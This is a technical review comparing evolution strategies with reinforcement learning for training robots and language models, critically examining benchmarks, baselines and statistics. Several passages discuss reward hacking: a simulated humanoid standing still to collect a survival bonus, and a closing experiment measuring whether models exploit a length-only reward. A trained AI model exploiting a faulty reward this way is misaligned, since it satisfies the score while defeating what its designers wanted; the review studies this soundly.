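A reward equal to $d'$ would be a much better example of a global score, because $d'$ is defined only for a set of questions. With 256 questions, a policy gradient could treat all 512 answers as one action, but this would increase the variance roughly 512 times. Alternatively, the program can recompute $d'$ with each question left out in turn and use the difference from the full $d'$ as that question's reward. The left-out value doesn't depend on the answers to that question, so it acts as a baseline and introduces no bias. This recovers most of the benefit of separate rewards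 without generating any new answers. The full $M$-fold increase in variance remains when nobody can rerun the scorer on part of a batch, as when a person gives one overall rating to a day's worth of replies.

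## Experiments before 2025: games, robots and the first language models

In theory, evolutionary search gets harder as the number of dimensions grows, and researchers expected the same in practice. They commonly believed that it worked poorly on networks with more than about 10,000 weights, according to *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Zhang, Clune and Stanley, 2017). Experiments at OpenAI in 2017 gave strong evidence against that belief.

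### Robots and Atari games

Salimans and colleagues tested ES on tasks that RL researchers already used as benchmarks. In some, the network controlled a robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo, such as a one-legged hopper or a humanoid, and scored points mainly by moving forward without falling over. The others were 51 Atari games, which the network played from the pixels on the screen. All the networks started from random weights. The robot networks had two hidden layers of 64 units, and the Atari networks had over a million weights.

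On the simulated robots, Salimans and colleagues compared ES with TRPO (trust region policy optimization), the policy gradient method that PPO later simplified. They trained TRPO for 5 million time steps and counted how many steps ES took to reach the same score. ES needed 0.3 times as many steps on a swimming robot, but 6.9 times as many on the hopper and 7.9 times as many on a two-legged walker. On the walker, ES made the first quarter of TRPO's progress in less than half as many steps as TRPO, but needed 5.7 times as many to get halfway.

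"Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning" (2017) compared ES on Atari games with published results for A3C, a policy gradient method with a value model. ES trained on a billion frames per game and A3C on 320 million, but both took about the same computation because ES does no backpropagation and has no value model. ES scored higher on 23 games and lower on 28, so the paper's summary that it matched A3C on most games is a bit generous. Scores on some games differed greatly, in both directions, with ES scoring 11,200 on Kangaroo to A3C's 106, but only 9.5 on Breakout to A3C's 552.

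The speed attracted more attention than the scores. Training the humanoid took 11 hours on one machine with 18 processor cores and 10 minutes on 1,440 cores. Training on an Atari game took an hour on 720 processors, compared with a day for A3C. ES runs efficiently across many machines because each one has the random seeds the others use. After an episode, a machine sends the others only its score, and they can all rebuild the noise and compute the same update. Machines running a policy gradient have to exchange whole gradients, with one entry per weight.

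In Pong, Salimans and colleagues varied how often the network chose an action, from every frame to every fourth frame, which changed the number of decisions per game about fourfold. ES learned at about the same rate in each case, as expected from the argument about episode length. They also compared two Atari networks of different sizes. The larger one did slightly better on average, so adding weights did not by itself make the search harder.

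Altered copies of a standard Atari network often pressed the same button whatever was on the screen, so ES had few differences between them to select on. Salimans and colleagues fixed this with virtual batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network using a fixed sample of game screens. They describe ES as brittle without such changes.

After this paper, ES looked like a good way to shorten training by using many processors, as long as it was practical to simulate up to ten times as much experience.

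### How easy the benchmarks were

A year later, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, showed that the robot tasks did not need neural networks. Their policies were linear, so each action was a weighted sum of the robot's sensor readings. They trained these policies with a finite-difference search in mirrored pairs, scoring each policy once with some noise added to its weights and once with the same noise subtracted, then comparing the two scores. They refined this search by dividing each update by the standard deviation of the scores, much as Qiu and colleagues later did, by rescaling the sensor readings to a common range and, in some versions, by dropping the noise directions whose better score was lowest.

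The table gives the number of simulated time steps, in millions, that each method needed to reach the same score.

| Robot | TRPO | ES | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 4.59 | 1.39 | 0.06 |
| Hopper | 4.56 | 31.6 | 2.00 |
| HalfCheetah | 5.00 | 2.88 | 0.59 |
| Walker2d | 4.81 | 37.9 | 8.14 |

Random search took 16 hours of processor time on the humanoid, compared with 240 hours for ES on 1,440 cores. It also used far fewer altered copies. Its best settings ranged from one pair per update on the swimmer to 230 pairs on the humanoid.

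Success on a benchmark that a linear controller can solve is weak evidence that a method can train a large network. Linear policies also favour parameter-space search, as do the small controllers that Vemula and colleagues tested. *Exploration in Action Space* (2020) gives an example in which random search covers 17 dimensions in parameter space and 6,000 in action space, where every action at every time step counts separately, whereas a language model's parameter space is larger than its action space.

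Mania and colleagues also found a problem with the reward in the standard humanoid task, which gives 5 points for every time step without a fall. A humanoid that stands still for 1,000 steps therefore scores almost 5,000. Random search kept finding policies that stood still until they removed this bonus during training. They call these policies local optima, but the designers wanted a robot that walks, so the policies also fit the definition of reward hacking, which searching in parameter space did not prevent.

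The results were not especially steady either. With tuned settings and 100 random seeds, the method succeeded about 70% of the time on most of the robots and only 20% of the time on the walker. Some of the humanoids hopped on one leg or walked backwards. Mania and colleagues concluded that the usual three to six seeds give little evidence of how reliable a method is, and that published sample counts are less informative than they seem because they leave out the episodes spent on tuning. The counts in their own table also leave out those episodes, since the table uses the best settings from a grid search.

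### How closely ES follows the gradient

Zhang and colleagues, at Uber's AI lab, tested how accurate the ES estimate of the gradient was. The true gradient isn't known in RL tasks, so they used MNIST, a set of labeled images of handwritten digits, where backpropagation computes the exact gradient for any batch. Their network had 3,274,634 weights, and the score was the negative of the ordinary training loss. This score changes smoothly with the weights, so the test was easier than one with right-or-wrong rewards.

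The code that Salimans and colleagues had released used 10,000 altered copies per update. With that number, the correlation between the ES estimate and the true gradient averaged 3.9% and hardly changed over 2,000 updates. For comparison, the exact gradients from two different batches of 50 images have a correlation of only 39%. The network still reached 96.99% accuracy, compared with 98.69% for ordinary gradient descent after the same number of updates. It made more than twice as many errors, but that is surprisingly few for updates almost at right angles to the gradient.

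The theoretical formula, $\sqrt{N/d}$, predicts a correlation of 5.5% for 10,000 copies, but the measured correlation was 3.9%, which the formula predicts for 5,000. This would be expected if the copies came in mirrored pairs, as in the method of Salimans and colleagues, because the two copies in a pair measure the slope along the same direction.

To find out what a better estimate would buy, Zhang and colleagues took the exact gradient and added enough random noise to bring the correlation down to a chosen level. At the level of ES with 10,000 copies, this imitation had a learning curve almost identical to the real one, down to the small fluctuations. Over 40,000 updates, it gave these accuracies:

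- exact gradient: 99.11%
- 20% correlation: 98.99%
- 4% correlation: 98.39%

Reaching a correlation of 20% took about 274,000 copies. A smaller network of 28,938 weights also needed a large population. With 10,000 copies it levelled off at around 98.7%, and training it for twice as long did not get it past 99%, but using 50,000 copies did.

The experiment is encouraging for ES because it shows that a very poor estimate of the gradient is enough to learn a task well. But keeping even a 3.9% correlation requires the population to grow in proportion to the number of weights, which means about 21 million copies per update for a model with 7 billion weights. Zhang and colleagues also warned that lessons from MNIST may not carry over to other problems, even ones with a similar number of weights.

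### What "robust" meant in 2017

Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) argued in a companion paper, *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, that ES does more than follow the gradient. Because it favours plateaus over narrow peaks, it should find weights that still work after a random change. They first showed this on toy problems with two variables. In one, the score rises towards the centre of the map but drops to zero in a small hole in the middle. With a large σ, ES put the centre of its cloud in the hole because most of the copies landed on the high ground around it. With a very small σ, it stopped at the edge of the hole, as ordinary gradient-following did.

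The next experiment used a humanoid controlled by a network of about 167,000 weights. The researchers trained ten models with each of three methods: ES, TRPO and a genetic algorithm. The genetic algorithm came from *Deep Neuroevolution* (2017), where it had evolved networks with over four million weights. ES used 10,000 episodes per update and a σ of 0.02. All the models chosen for the comparison scored about 6,000.

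For each model, Lehman and colleagues made 1,000 randomly altered copies and averaged each copy's score over 100 episodes. The robustness score was the copies' median score divided by the unaltered model's score. A value of 0.5 means the typical altered copy did half as well as the original. The ES models were significantly more robust than those from either other method (p < 0.01).

The paper measured how much reward a walking controller keeps when someone adds noise to its weights. It did not test reward hacking, since the experiment had no loophole to exploit and all three methods had reached the same reward. The test also used the same amount of noise that ES had trained with, while TRPO had never trained with noise in its weights. Lehman and colleagues speculated that such models might also withstand other kinds of disturbance, but left this to be tested later.

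Qiu and colleagues rely on this paper in their argument about reward hacking. They say the 167,000-weight network was trained with both ES and a finite-difference estimator, but Lehman and colleagues used finite differences only on the toy problems. The argument also needs separate evidence that robust weights lead to honest behaviour, because a policy that exploits a loophole can be just as robust as one that doesn't if policies with similar weights exploit it too. The humanoid that stands still may well be an example.

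The effect also depends on σ. Lehman and colleagues say that lowering it makes ES behave more like plain gradient-following, and Zhang and colleagues found almost no difference between the two at a σ of 0.002. Qiu and colleagues use 0.001, but their model has about 40,000 times as many weights as the humanoid's network, so the earlier σ values don't show which behaviour to expect.

### MeZO and the first large language models

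The first convincing use of this kind of search on large language models came from people trying to save memory. Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, proposed MeZO, a memory-efficient zeroth-order optimizer ("zeroth-order" means that it uses only values of the function, not its derivatives). Each update takes two evaluations of the training loss $L$ on a batch of examples:

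$$\hat g = \frac{L(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon) - L(\theta - \sigma\varepsilon)}{2\sigma}\, \varepsilon$$

MeZO then takes a step against $\hat g$ to lower the loss. This is ES with a population of two. MeZO changes the weights in place and regenerates the noise from a seed, so tuning needs no more memory than running the model. Backpropagation has to store the gradient and intermediate results from every layer, and the popular optimizer Adam also keeps a running history of past gradients. Ordinary fine-tuning of OPT-13B, an open model with 13 billion weights, took 12 times as much memory as MeZO. A single 80-gigabyte graphics card could tune a 30-billion-weight model with MeZO but only a 2.7-billion-weight model with backpropagation.

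On OPT-13B, MeZO came within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning, or beat it, on 7 of 11 language tasks, counting the best of three versions of MeZO on each task. Two of those versions train only a small set of added weights. The third, which changes all 13 billion weights, met the same standard on 6 tasks. On judging whether a film review is positive, this full version scored 91.4% and ordinary fine-tuning 92.0%, but on CB, a small test of whether one statement follows from another, the scores were 67.9% and 83.9%. MeZO took 20,000 updates and fine-tuning with backpropagation took 625, although each MeZO update was much faster. On a 30-billion-weight model, Malladi and colleagues report that MeZO needed half as many GPU-hours as fine-tuning with backpropagation.

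According to worst-case theory, MeZO should not work on a model with 13 billion weights, because a single pair of perturbed copies gives an estimate whose cosine with the gradient is about 0.000009. Malladi and colleagues attribute its success to the pretrained model and the prompts. In their theory, the number of directions that matter is much smaller than the number of weights. In preliminary experiments, MeZO worked only when a prompt made the task resemble ordinary text prediction, for example by adding "It was" after a film review and comparing the probabilities of "great" and "terrible". A pretrained model can already do most of such a task before tuning starts, whereas the networks of Salimans and colleagues started from random weights.

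Most of these experiments used a loss based on the probability that the model gave to the known correct answer. This loss had a useful slope, so they were not tuning on a single score in the sense of RL. But Malladi and colleagues also tried using accuracy itself as the objective, on RoBERTa-large, a model with 350 million weights. Replacing the usual loss with accuracy lowered the result only slightly on film reviews, from 93.3% to 92.7%, but much more on TREC, which asks the model to sort questions by type, from 94.3% to 68.6%. Tuning on accuracy still beat the untuned model on both tasks; the untuned model scored 32.0% on TREC.

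MeZO also complicates the claim by Qiu and colleagues to be the first to apply ES successfully to all the weights of a billion-weight language model. They cite it as a related method and say that it performed no better than other baselines. The two algorithms differ mainly in how many copies they use and how they normalise scores. The new steps in 2025 were tuning models of this size on rewards for whole generated answers and comparing the results with RL.

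### Expectations by 2024

These results left the impression that ES runs well in parallel but needs very large populations. According to Qiu and colleagues, earlier studies had used 10,000 or more copies of models with a few million weights at most. Researchers applying evolutionary methods to language models therefore mostly reduced the number of weights they tuned. One group tuned the 325 weights of a model's last layer, and another tuned small added modules with up to 1,600 weights.

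The evidence that such large populations were necessary was weaker than commonly believed. Zhang and colleagues had shown that more copies give a better gradient estimate and higher accuracy on MNIST, but nobody had shown that learning required at least 10,000. Mania and colleagues succeeded with 230 pairs or fewer, and Malladi and colleagues found in brief tests that one pair per update was most efficient. But Mania's team trained linear controllers, and Malladi's team mostly used a smooth loss on tasks with known answers, so neither result showed whether a small population could improve a model that writes a long chain of reasoning and receives a single score at the end.

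## Accuracy tests on language models since 2025

Earlier experiments had not included tasks like Countdown. Qiu and colleagues released their first Countdown results in September 2025 and a revised paper in February 2026. The ES results stayed the same in the revision, but new RL baselines halved ES's average lead over the best RL run.

### Countdown

The experiment covered seven chat models, four from the Qwen2.5 family and three from the Llama 3 family, with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights. The models were trained on 200 puzzles and tested on 2,000 others, so they could not score well by memorising answers. ES ran for 500 iterations, and in each one 30 copies of the model attempted all 200 puzzles, for a total of 3 million sample evaluations, or 15,000 answers per training puzzle. Qiu and colleagues stopped each RL run at the same total.

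The reward seems to be 1 point for a correct expression plus 0.1 for the requested format, since the example printed in the paper earns 1.1. In that example, a 3-billion-weight Qwen model tuned for 400 iterations of ES has to make 17 from 49, 41 and 73. It first tries 49 + 41 − 73, which is correct, but it adds 49 and 41 to get 80, arrives at 7, and rejects 7 as too high. Several attempts later it finds 49 − (73 − 41), a rearrangement of the first expression, and earns the full reward. The addition error doesn't lower the reward because the checker evaluates only the final expression.

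The table gives the percentage of test puzzles that each model solved. The numbers in brackets are GRPO group sizes.

| Model | Untuned | ES | PPO | GRPO (8) | GRPO (30) | GRPO, VERL | Dr. GRPO, VERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.1 | 14.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 13.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.7 | 37.3 | 14.2 | 13.9 | 14.8 | 27.8 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.0 | 60.5 | 20.1 | 30.9 | 32.5 | 37.8 | 43.8 |
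| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 66.8 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 52.8 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.4 | 16.8 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 13.0 | 14.9 | 13.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 | 51.6 | 35.3 | 39.4 | 38.8 | 42.5 | 47.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 61.2 | 42.8 | 49.9 | 51.3 | 46.9 | 50.2 |

The ES column shows that thirty copies per update were enough to improve every model, by an average of 36 percentage points, on a task with a global score and long answers. Neither the worst-case theory nor the 2017 experiments gave any reason to expect this.

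How ES compares with RL depends on which RL column is used. The first version of the paper had only PPO and the two older GRPO columns. The revision added two sets of runs with VERL, an open-source RL library. One set used ordinary GRPO, and the other used Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide the advantages by the group's standard deviation. The Dr. GRPO runs also had no KL penalty and divided each answer's summed token terms by a fixed 1,024 instead of by the answer's length.

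### What the new baselines changed

In September 2025, Qiu and colleagues reported that ES raised the accuracy of their smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, from 0.1% to 14.4%, while the best RL run reached 0.5%. They explained that RL can't find better answers to learn from when the initial model is so weak, whereas ES changes the model directly and may create a better one to explore from. They also cited a finding by the developers of TinyZero, a small open replication of a reasoning model, that a base model of this size fails to learn reasoning.

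With VERL, plain GRPO reached 13.0% on the same model and Dr. GRPO reached 13.5%, so RL could learn on it after all. The original explanation, that RL had nothing to learn from, was already doubtful, because a model that is right 0.1% of the time produces about 3,000 correct answers in 3 million attempts, even if it never improves. The older GRPO runs had correct answers to learn from but failed to use them.

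Qiu and colleagues don't isolate the cause of the difference between the VERL run and the runs on the older code. The VERL run of GRPO used a β of 0.001, a learning rate of 0.000001 and groups of eight. The sweep over the older code had already tried those values of β and the learning rate, which leaves the code itself and settings outside the sweep as possible causes. One candidate is the batch size of 1,024. When 0.1% of answers are right, only about 0.8% of groups of eight contain a right answer, so a batch of 100 groups will often have no such group, while a batch of 1,024 would have about eight.

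The next table shows ES's lead over the best RL run on each model, in percentage points, before and after the VERL runs.

| Model | Lead in September 2025 | Lead in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 13.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 22.5 | 6.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 28.0 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.2 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.9 | 9.9 |
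| Average | 14.4 | 7.0 |

The 0.9-point lead on the smallest Qwen model could easily be chance. With 2,000 test puzzles, the standard error of the difference between two scores near 14% is about 1.1 points, if the two sets of results are treated as independent. The 1.9-point lead on the smallest Llama model isn't conclusive either. But the lead on the 3B Qwen model is more than ten standard errors, so the choice of test puzzles can't explain it. These calculations leave out variation between training runs, which the table doesn't show.

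Qiu and colleagues also dropped their 2025 claim that ES needed less than 20% of RL's sample evaluations to reach the same accuracy in most cases. In the revised paper, they say only that ES stayed ahead throughout training. The earlier claim would have been hard to defend for a model on which the two methods finish a point apart.

The revised introduction still lists as an advantage of ES that RL "failed on some LLMs", but in the new table, the VERL runs improved all seven models by at least 12.9 points each.

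### Tuning of the RL runs

A comparison between two training methods depends on how carefully the weaker one was tuned. For PPO and the older GRPO code, Qiu and colleagues tried two values of β and two learning rates on each model, four combinations in all. For both algorithms, each combination was best on at least one model. This supports their claim that RL is sensitive to its settings. It also suggests that the grid was too small, because with only two values per setting, the better one is always at the edge of the tested range, and a still better value may lie just outside it.

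According to the caption of the results table, every RL experiment had its own grid search. But the appendix describes a search only for the older code, and lists the library's standard configuration for mathematical reasoning for the VERL runs. So on most of the models, the strongest RL baselines were not tuned for Countdown. Searching around the default settings could hardly have made them worse, and the results on Llama 3.1 8B hint that it might have helped. On that model, the older GRPO code, with a sweep and groups of 30, scored 51.3%, higher than either VERL run.

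ES worked without per-model tuning, using the same σ, learning rate and population on models that differ sixteenfold in size. This is a practical advantage over the older RL code, but much less of one over VERL, whose defaults were also the same for all seven models.

The comparison may also understate how well ES performs, because Qiu and colleagues used it without the usual refinements. Both methods had the same number of sample evaluations, but RL used more computation because it also has to run backpropagation on its answers. RL would have generated fewer answers if the two methods had been given equal computation instead.

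The work appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, in July 2026. Its ICML abstract repeats the claims of the February revision and contains no numbers. Qiu and colleagues again state on their poster that they ran a separate grid search for each RL experiment.

### Mathematics

Countdown is a narrow task with an unlimited supply of similar puzzles, and few people have put much effort into getting RL to do it well. But several groups have published RL recipes for mathematics since early 2025, and the revised paper compares ES with three of the resulting models: SimpleRL-Zero, OpenReasoner-Zero and Oat-Zero. All three started from Qwen2.5-series models with about 7 billion weights. SimpleRL-Zero stays close to the basic recipe, while Oat-Zero uses the Dr. GRPO changes.

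Qiu and colleagues trained with ES on a reward of 1 for an answer that matches the reference and 0 for anything else, with no reward for format. They used the same program as Oat-Zero to extract and check the answers. Here they claim only that ES is competitive with the RL models, not that it leads by 17 points, and on the ICML poster they call the results a promising starting point.

Even parity is slightly generous to ES, because of how they chose which versions of the model to report. A training run produces a series of checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights. Normally a developer picks one by its score on a validation set and then reports its score on a separate test set. Qiu and colleagues had no validation set and reported three checkpoints:

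- The first came after 336 updates, and they chose it for its high average score over the evaluation sets.
- The second started from the weights after 160 updates and had ten more updates with a changed learning rate.
- The third came after 192 updates, and they chose it because it had the highest score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

Picking the highest of several noisy scores makes a model look better than it is. If a model solves 80% of problems of this kind, its score on 500 of them has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If ten checkpoints were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would be about 2.8 points too high on average. Checkpoints from one run make many of the same mistakes, so the true bias is probably smaller. This bias affects the third checkpoint's MATH500 score directly and its scores on the other benchmarks much less.

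Qiu and colleagues say that this is standard practice in the literature. If so, the published RL scores may have a similar bias. A larger problem is that they didn't train the RL models themselves. They compared finished models from separate projects, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the algorithm, which the Countdown experiment tries to do. It does show that a very plain form of ES can bring a 7-billion-weight model to roughly the same scores as good RL recipes.

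In *Evolutionary Strategies at Scale lead to Catastrophic Forgetting*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) also report that ES comes close to GRPO on mathematics and reasoning, but damages earlier skills. Hoy and colleagues found that the two methods reached similar accuracy but changed the weights very differently.

### Two puzzles without an RL run

The revised paper also applies ES to two puzzles that the untuned models mostly fail. Neither experiment included an RL run, so the results are evidence of what ES can do, but not of whether it does better than RL.

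The first test is Sudoku on a 4 × 4 grid with the digits 1 to 4. Qiu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on 800 grids and tested it on 200 others. The share of test grids it solved rose from 2% to 66.5% according to the appendix, and from 2.5% to 69.5% according to the main table. The two sources differ by at most six grids, which doesn't affect the conclusion.

ES used 64 million sample evaluations to get this result, 21 times as many as for Countdown. It ran for 2,500 iterations with 32 copies, and every copy attempted all 800 grids in each iteration.

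The second puzzle is ARC-AGI, in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The model received the colours as numbers and had to write the rule as a Python function. Training used 200 tasks, 50 copies and 1,500 iterations, and the tuned model solved more of the 200 test tasks than the original. The appendix has no RL run for comparison. It instead cites a 2025 report by someone else, in which GRPO brought only minimal gains on ARC-AGI and mainly taught the model to rerank solutions it could already produce. The Countdown results are a good reason to be wary of such evidence, because in September 2025 a reader could have cited the 0.5% on Qwen2.5 0.5B in the same way.

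### Agents that act over many turns

The theoretical argument for ES is strongest when a model takes many actions before it gets a score. An agent is a language model that repeatedly takes an action, sees what happened, and decides what to do next. In *Agentic ESOpt*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that ES is the better method for agents, and they trained with RL for comparison.

Their main test is a Sudoku in which each turn can fill at most one cell, so a grid with 5, 10 or 15 blank cells takes at least that many turns. The agent gets a score only at the end, for a completely solved grid. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, separately for each number of blanks. ES used a population of 32 and GRPO used groups of eight, which required roughly the same amount of computation.

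They made one change to the algorithm of Qiu and colleagues, which was to shrink the noise scale during training. For a smooth score, the gap between the average score of the copies, $J_\sigma$, and the score of the central model, $J$, grows with the square of σ:

$$J_\sigma(\theta) \approx J(\theta) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\, \text{Tr}\big(\nabla^2 J(\theta)\big)$$

The last factor is the sum of the score's curvatures over all the weights. It is strongly negative at a sharp peak, which is why ES prefers plateaus, and halving σ cuts the gap to a quarter. Zheng and colleagues start with a large σ, to explore widely and favour flat regions, and reduce it along half a cosine wave from $\sigma_0$ to a final value $\sigma_T$:

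$$\sigma_t = \sigma_T + (\sigma_0 - \sigma_T)\, \frac{1 + \cos(\pi t/T)}{2}$$

$t$ is the current update and $T$ is the total number of updates. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles solved, averaged over three evaluation runs. The two GRPO columns differ in how the model sampled its answers during training. In the restricted version, it sampled only from the most likely tokens and at a lower temperature, which shifts probability towards the most likely ones. In the unrestricted version, it sampled from its full probability distribution.

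| Minimum turns | Untuned | PPO | GRPO, restricted | GRPO, unrestricted | ES, fixed σ | ES, shrinking σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.5 | 90.6 | 80.2 | 85.4 | 85.4 | 89.6 |
| 10 | 31.3 | 56.3 | 44.8 | 67.7 | 55.2 | 62.5 |
| 15 | 10.4 | 0.0 | 30.2 | 40.6 | 42.7 | 53.1 |

In these results, PPO is best at 5 turns, GRPO at 10, and ES at 15. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that ES improves relative to RL as tasks get longer. They derive this prediction from the same variance argument as Salimans and colleagues, with turns in place of time steps.

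The figures are weaker evidence that longer tasks favour ES than they first appear, because ES does not gain steadily on GRPO as the number of turns increases. With a shrinking σ, ES is 4.2 points ahead of unrestricted GRPO at 5 turns, 5.2 behind at 10, and 12.5 ahead at 15. With a fixed σ, the form Qiu and colleagues use, it is level at 5 turns, 12.5 points behind at 10, and 2.1 ahead at 15.

The sample is also small, with 32 training puzzles and 32 test puzzles for each length, so the 12.5-point lead at 15 turns amounts to 17 puzzles solved against 13. The standard error of that difference could be as large as 12 points if the two scores are independent, though it would be smaller if both models found the same puzzles hard. Zheng and colleagues report standard deviations of 1 to 6 points for ES and GRPO, but these come from running the evaluation three times on the same puzzles, so they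 don't measure how the result would change with other puzzles.

PPO's run at 15 turns failed. It scored zero, while the untuned model solved 10% of these puzzles, so training removed an ability the model had. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the value model, which never learned to predict anything useful from a reward that came only at the end. The same difficulty led *DeepSeekMath* to do without a value model. It is a fair criticism of PPO on this kind of task, but it has little bearing on GRPO, which has no value model.

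In the 15-turn task, the agent could take up to 45 turns, and the RL-trained agents usually reached that limit. GRPO's turn count began to fall only around the sixtieth training step. The ES agent stayed close to the minimum throughout and ended at 15.4 turns. This difference is probably the experiment's best evidence for the credit assignment argument, since an agent that wastes turns gets no signal about which ones it wasted.

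The settings of both methods had large effects. Letting GRPO sample freely during training raised its score by 22.9 points at 10 turns and 10.4 points at 15. For ES at 15 turns, a fixed σ gave 42.7%, shrinking it to a small final value gave 53.1%, and shrinking it to zero gave 28.1%. Zheng and colleagues attribute the last result to overfitting. Score normalisation may also have contributed. As σ approaches zero, the copies become nearly identical, and the differences between their scores are mostly luck because these agents sample their answers even under ES. Normalisation keeps the updates the same size, so unless the learning rate shrinks too, the weights keep moving in largely random directions. The 25-point range from this one setting is evidence against the idea that ES is insensitive to its settings.

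### Agents with tools and browsers

Zheng and colleagues also trained the 4-billion-weight model to use tools. In the mathematics task, it could run Python code and was trained on 400 problems from the DAPO collection. In the other task, DocVQA, it answered questions about scanned documents using text recognition and image tools, and was trained on 50 questions. Agents usually took more than ten turns on these tasks. ES used a population of 16 and about half as much computation as GRPO.

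The table shows the average accuracy over four attempts per problem, in per cent.

| Test | Problems | Untuned | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO, held-out problems | 100 | 63.0 | 68.8 | 76.8 |
| AIME 2026, a mathematics competition | 30 | 55.8 | 58.3 | 70.8 |
| DocVQA | 100 | 40.3 | 48.0 | 52.5 |

These results are more persuasive than the Sudoku results. ES leads on all three tests, by 8.3 points on average, and AIME tests transfer because the model didn't train on AIME problems. On the DAPO problems, the ES-tuned model also beat an untuned model from the same series with 27 billion weights, which scored 65.8%. However, the test sets are small, and each has only one GRPO result. On Sudoku, changing the sampling moved GRPO's score by up to 23 points.

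In the paper's largest experiment, Zheng and colleagues used ES with a population of only eight to tune all the weights of Qwen3.5-27B as a web agent, which must complete tasks on working copies of websites such as an online shop or a discussion forum. They did not run RL because training every weight of a model this large with backpropagation was impractical on their four 80-gigabyte graphics cards. Success on the 165 test tasks rose from 29.5% to 36.2%, or about 11 more tasks. The proprietary model GPT-5.4 got 34.1% with the same kind of interface.

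Trace2Skill achieved two thirds of that gain with less compute. It condenses records of the model's attempts into written advice for the prompt, without changing any weights, and it raised success to 33.9%. Adding the advice to the ES-tuned model brought success to 36.4%, hardly better than ES alone. A better prompt may therefore be the natural alternative to ES for models too large to train with RL.

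In a last set of tests, the model wrote short programs for problems such as finding the shortest route through a number of cities, and ES updated its weights during the search for better programs. This improved the outcome in 28 of 36 comparisons with the same search using a frozen model. On routes through 20 cities, for example, with 1,000 programs tried, the best programs found routes 10.4% longer than the optimum with ES and 11.2% longer with the frozen model. This use suits ES well because the updates reuse scores that the search already produces, but the tests again did not include RL.

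### Where the lead is large and where it disappears

In the revised Countdown figures, ES has its smallest lead over RL on small models, which Qiu and colleagues had first presented as a particular strength of ES. On the Llama models, the lead grows with size, from 1.9 points at 1 billion weights to 3.8 at 3 billion and 9.9 at 8 billion. On the Qwen models, it rises from 0.9 to 16.7 at 3 billion, then falls to 9.3 at 7 billion. Seven models from two families are too few to establish a rule about size, and none of these experiments compares the two methods above 8 billion weights.

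Length doesn't explain the pattern very well either. Countdown and the mathematics benchmarks both require long reasoning that is scored once at the end, yet ES is clearly ahead on Countdown and about level on mathematics. They differ more obviously in who trained the RL models. The mathematics comparisons used models that other groups had published as demonstrations of good RL, while the researchers proposing ES trained the RL baselines for Countdown and the agent tasks themselves. Because the task and the quality of the baseline change together, the evidence can't fully separate their effects. But the baseline alone can matter a great deal. When the software behind the Countdown table was changed, GRPO's score on one model rose from 0.3% to 13.0%, a gain nearly twice the average lead that ES still has.

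Zheng and colleagues describe earlier work on single-turn reasoning, including that of Qiu and colleagues, as showing slightly lower performance for ES than for RL. This is hard to reconcile with a table in which ES comes first on all seven models. The description may reflect what researchers in the area, including those who favour ES, expect to find once both methods have been tuned equally. A modest experiment would test this by properly sweeping the VERL settings on the 3- and 7-billion-weight Qwen models, with several training runs of each method. If ES kept its 16.7- and 9.3-point leads, that would be strong evidence that it learns Countdown better than RL does.

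## Tests of reward hacking and of stability between runs

The claims that ES hacks rewards less than RL and varies less between runs are based mainly on Qiu and colleagues' length task, in which "#%&" earns as much reward as "Red". A high score on their Countdown task doesn't show whether a model would exploit a faulty reward, or whether a second run would give the same result.

### The length experiment

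Qiu and colleagues tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model on only two prompts. One was "Solve: 3 + 5 =", with the reference answer "8". The other asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds, with the reference answer "No". The premises imply "Yes", but the error hardly matters because the reward depends only on the number of characters.

ES scored 30 altered copies per iteration and GRPO sampled 30 answers per prompt, so each method generated 60 answers per iteration and 60,000 over a run of 1,000 iterations. The researchers ran every setting four times with different random seeds. For ES, they tried three values of the noise scale σ and always set the learning rate to σ/2. For GRPO, they fixed the learning rate at 0.000005 and tried a β of 0 and ten values from 0.01 to 1.

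The test used eight new questions, such as the capital of France and 15% of 200, with 20 sampled answers to each. A reward of 1 means every answer had the reference length, and 0 means the answers missed it by 2,000 characters on average. The researchers also measured the KL divergence from the original model to estimate how much of its behaviour remained. The table lists the settings with an average reward above 0.85. The figures after ± are standard deviations over runs, and the misses in characters are calculated from the rewards.

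| Method | Setting | Reward | Average miss | KL divergence | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 266 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | sometimes |
| GRPO | β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 258 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | sometimes |
| GRPO | β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 178 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | none |
| GRPO | β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 238 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | none |
| ES | σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 222 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | none |
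| ES | σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 162 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | none |

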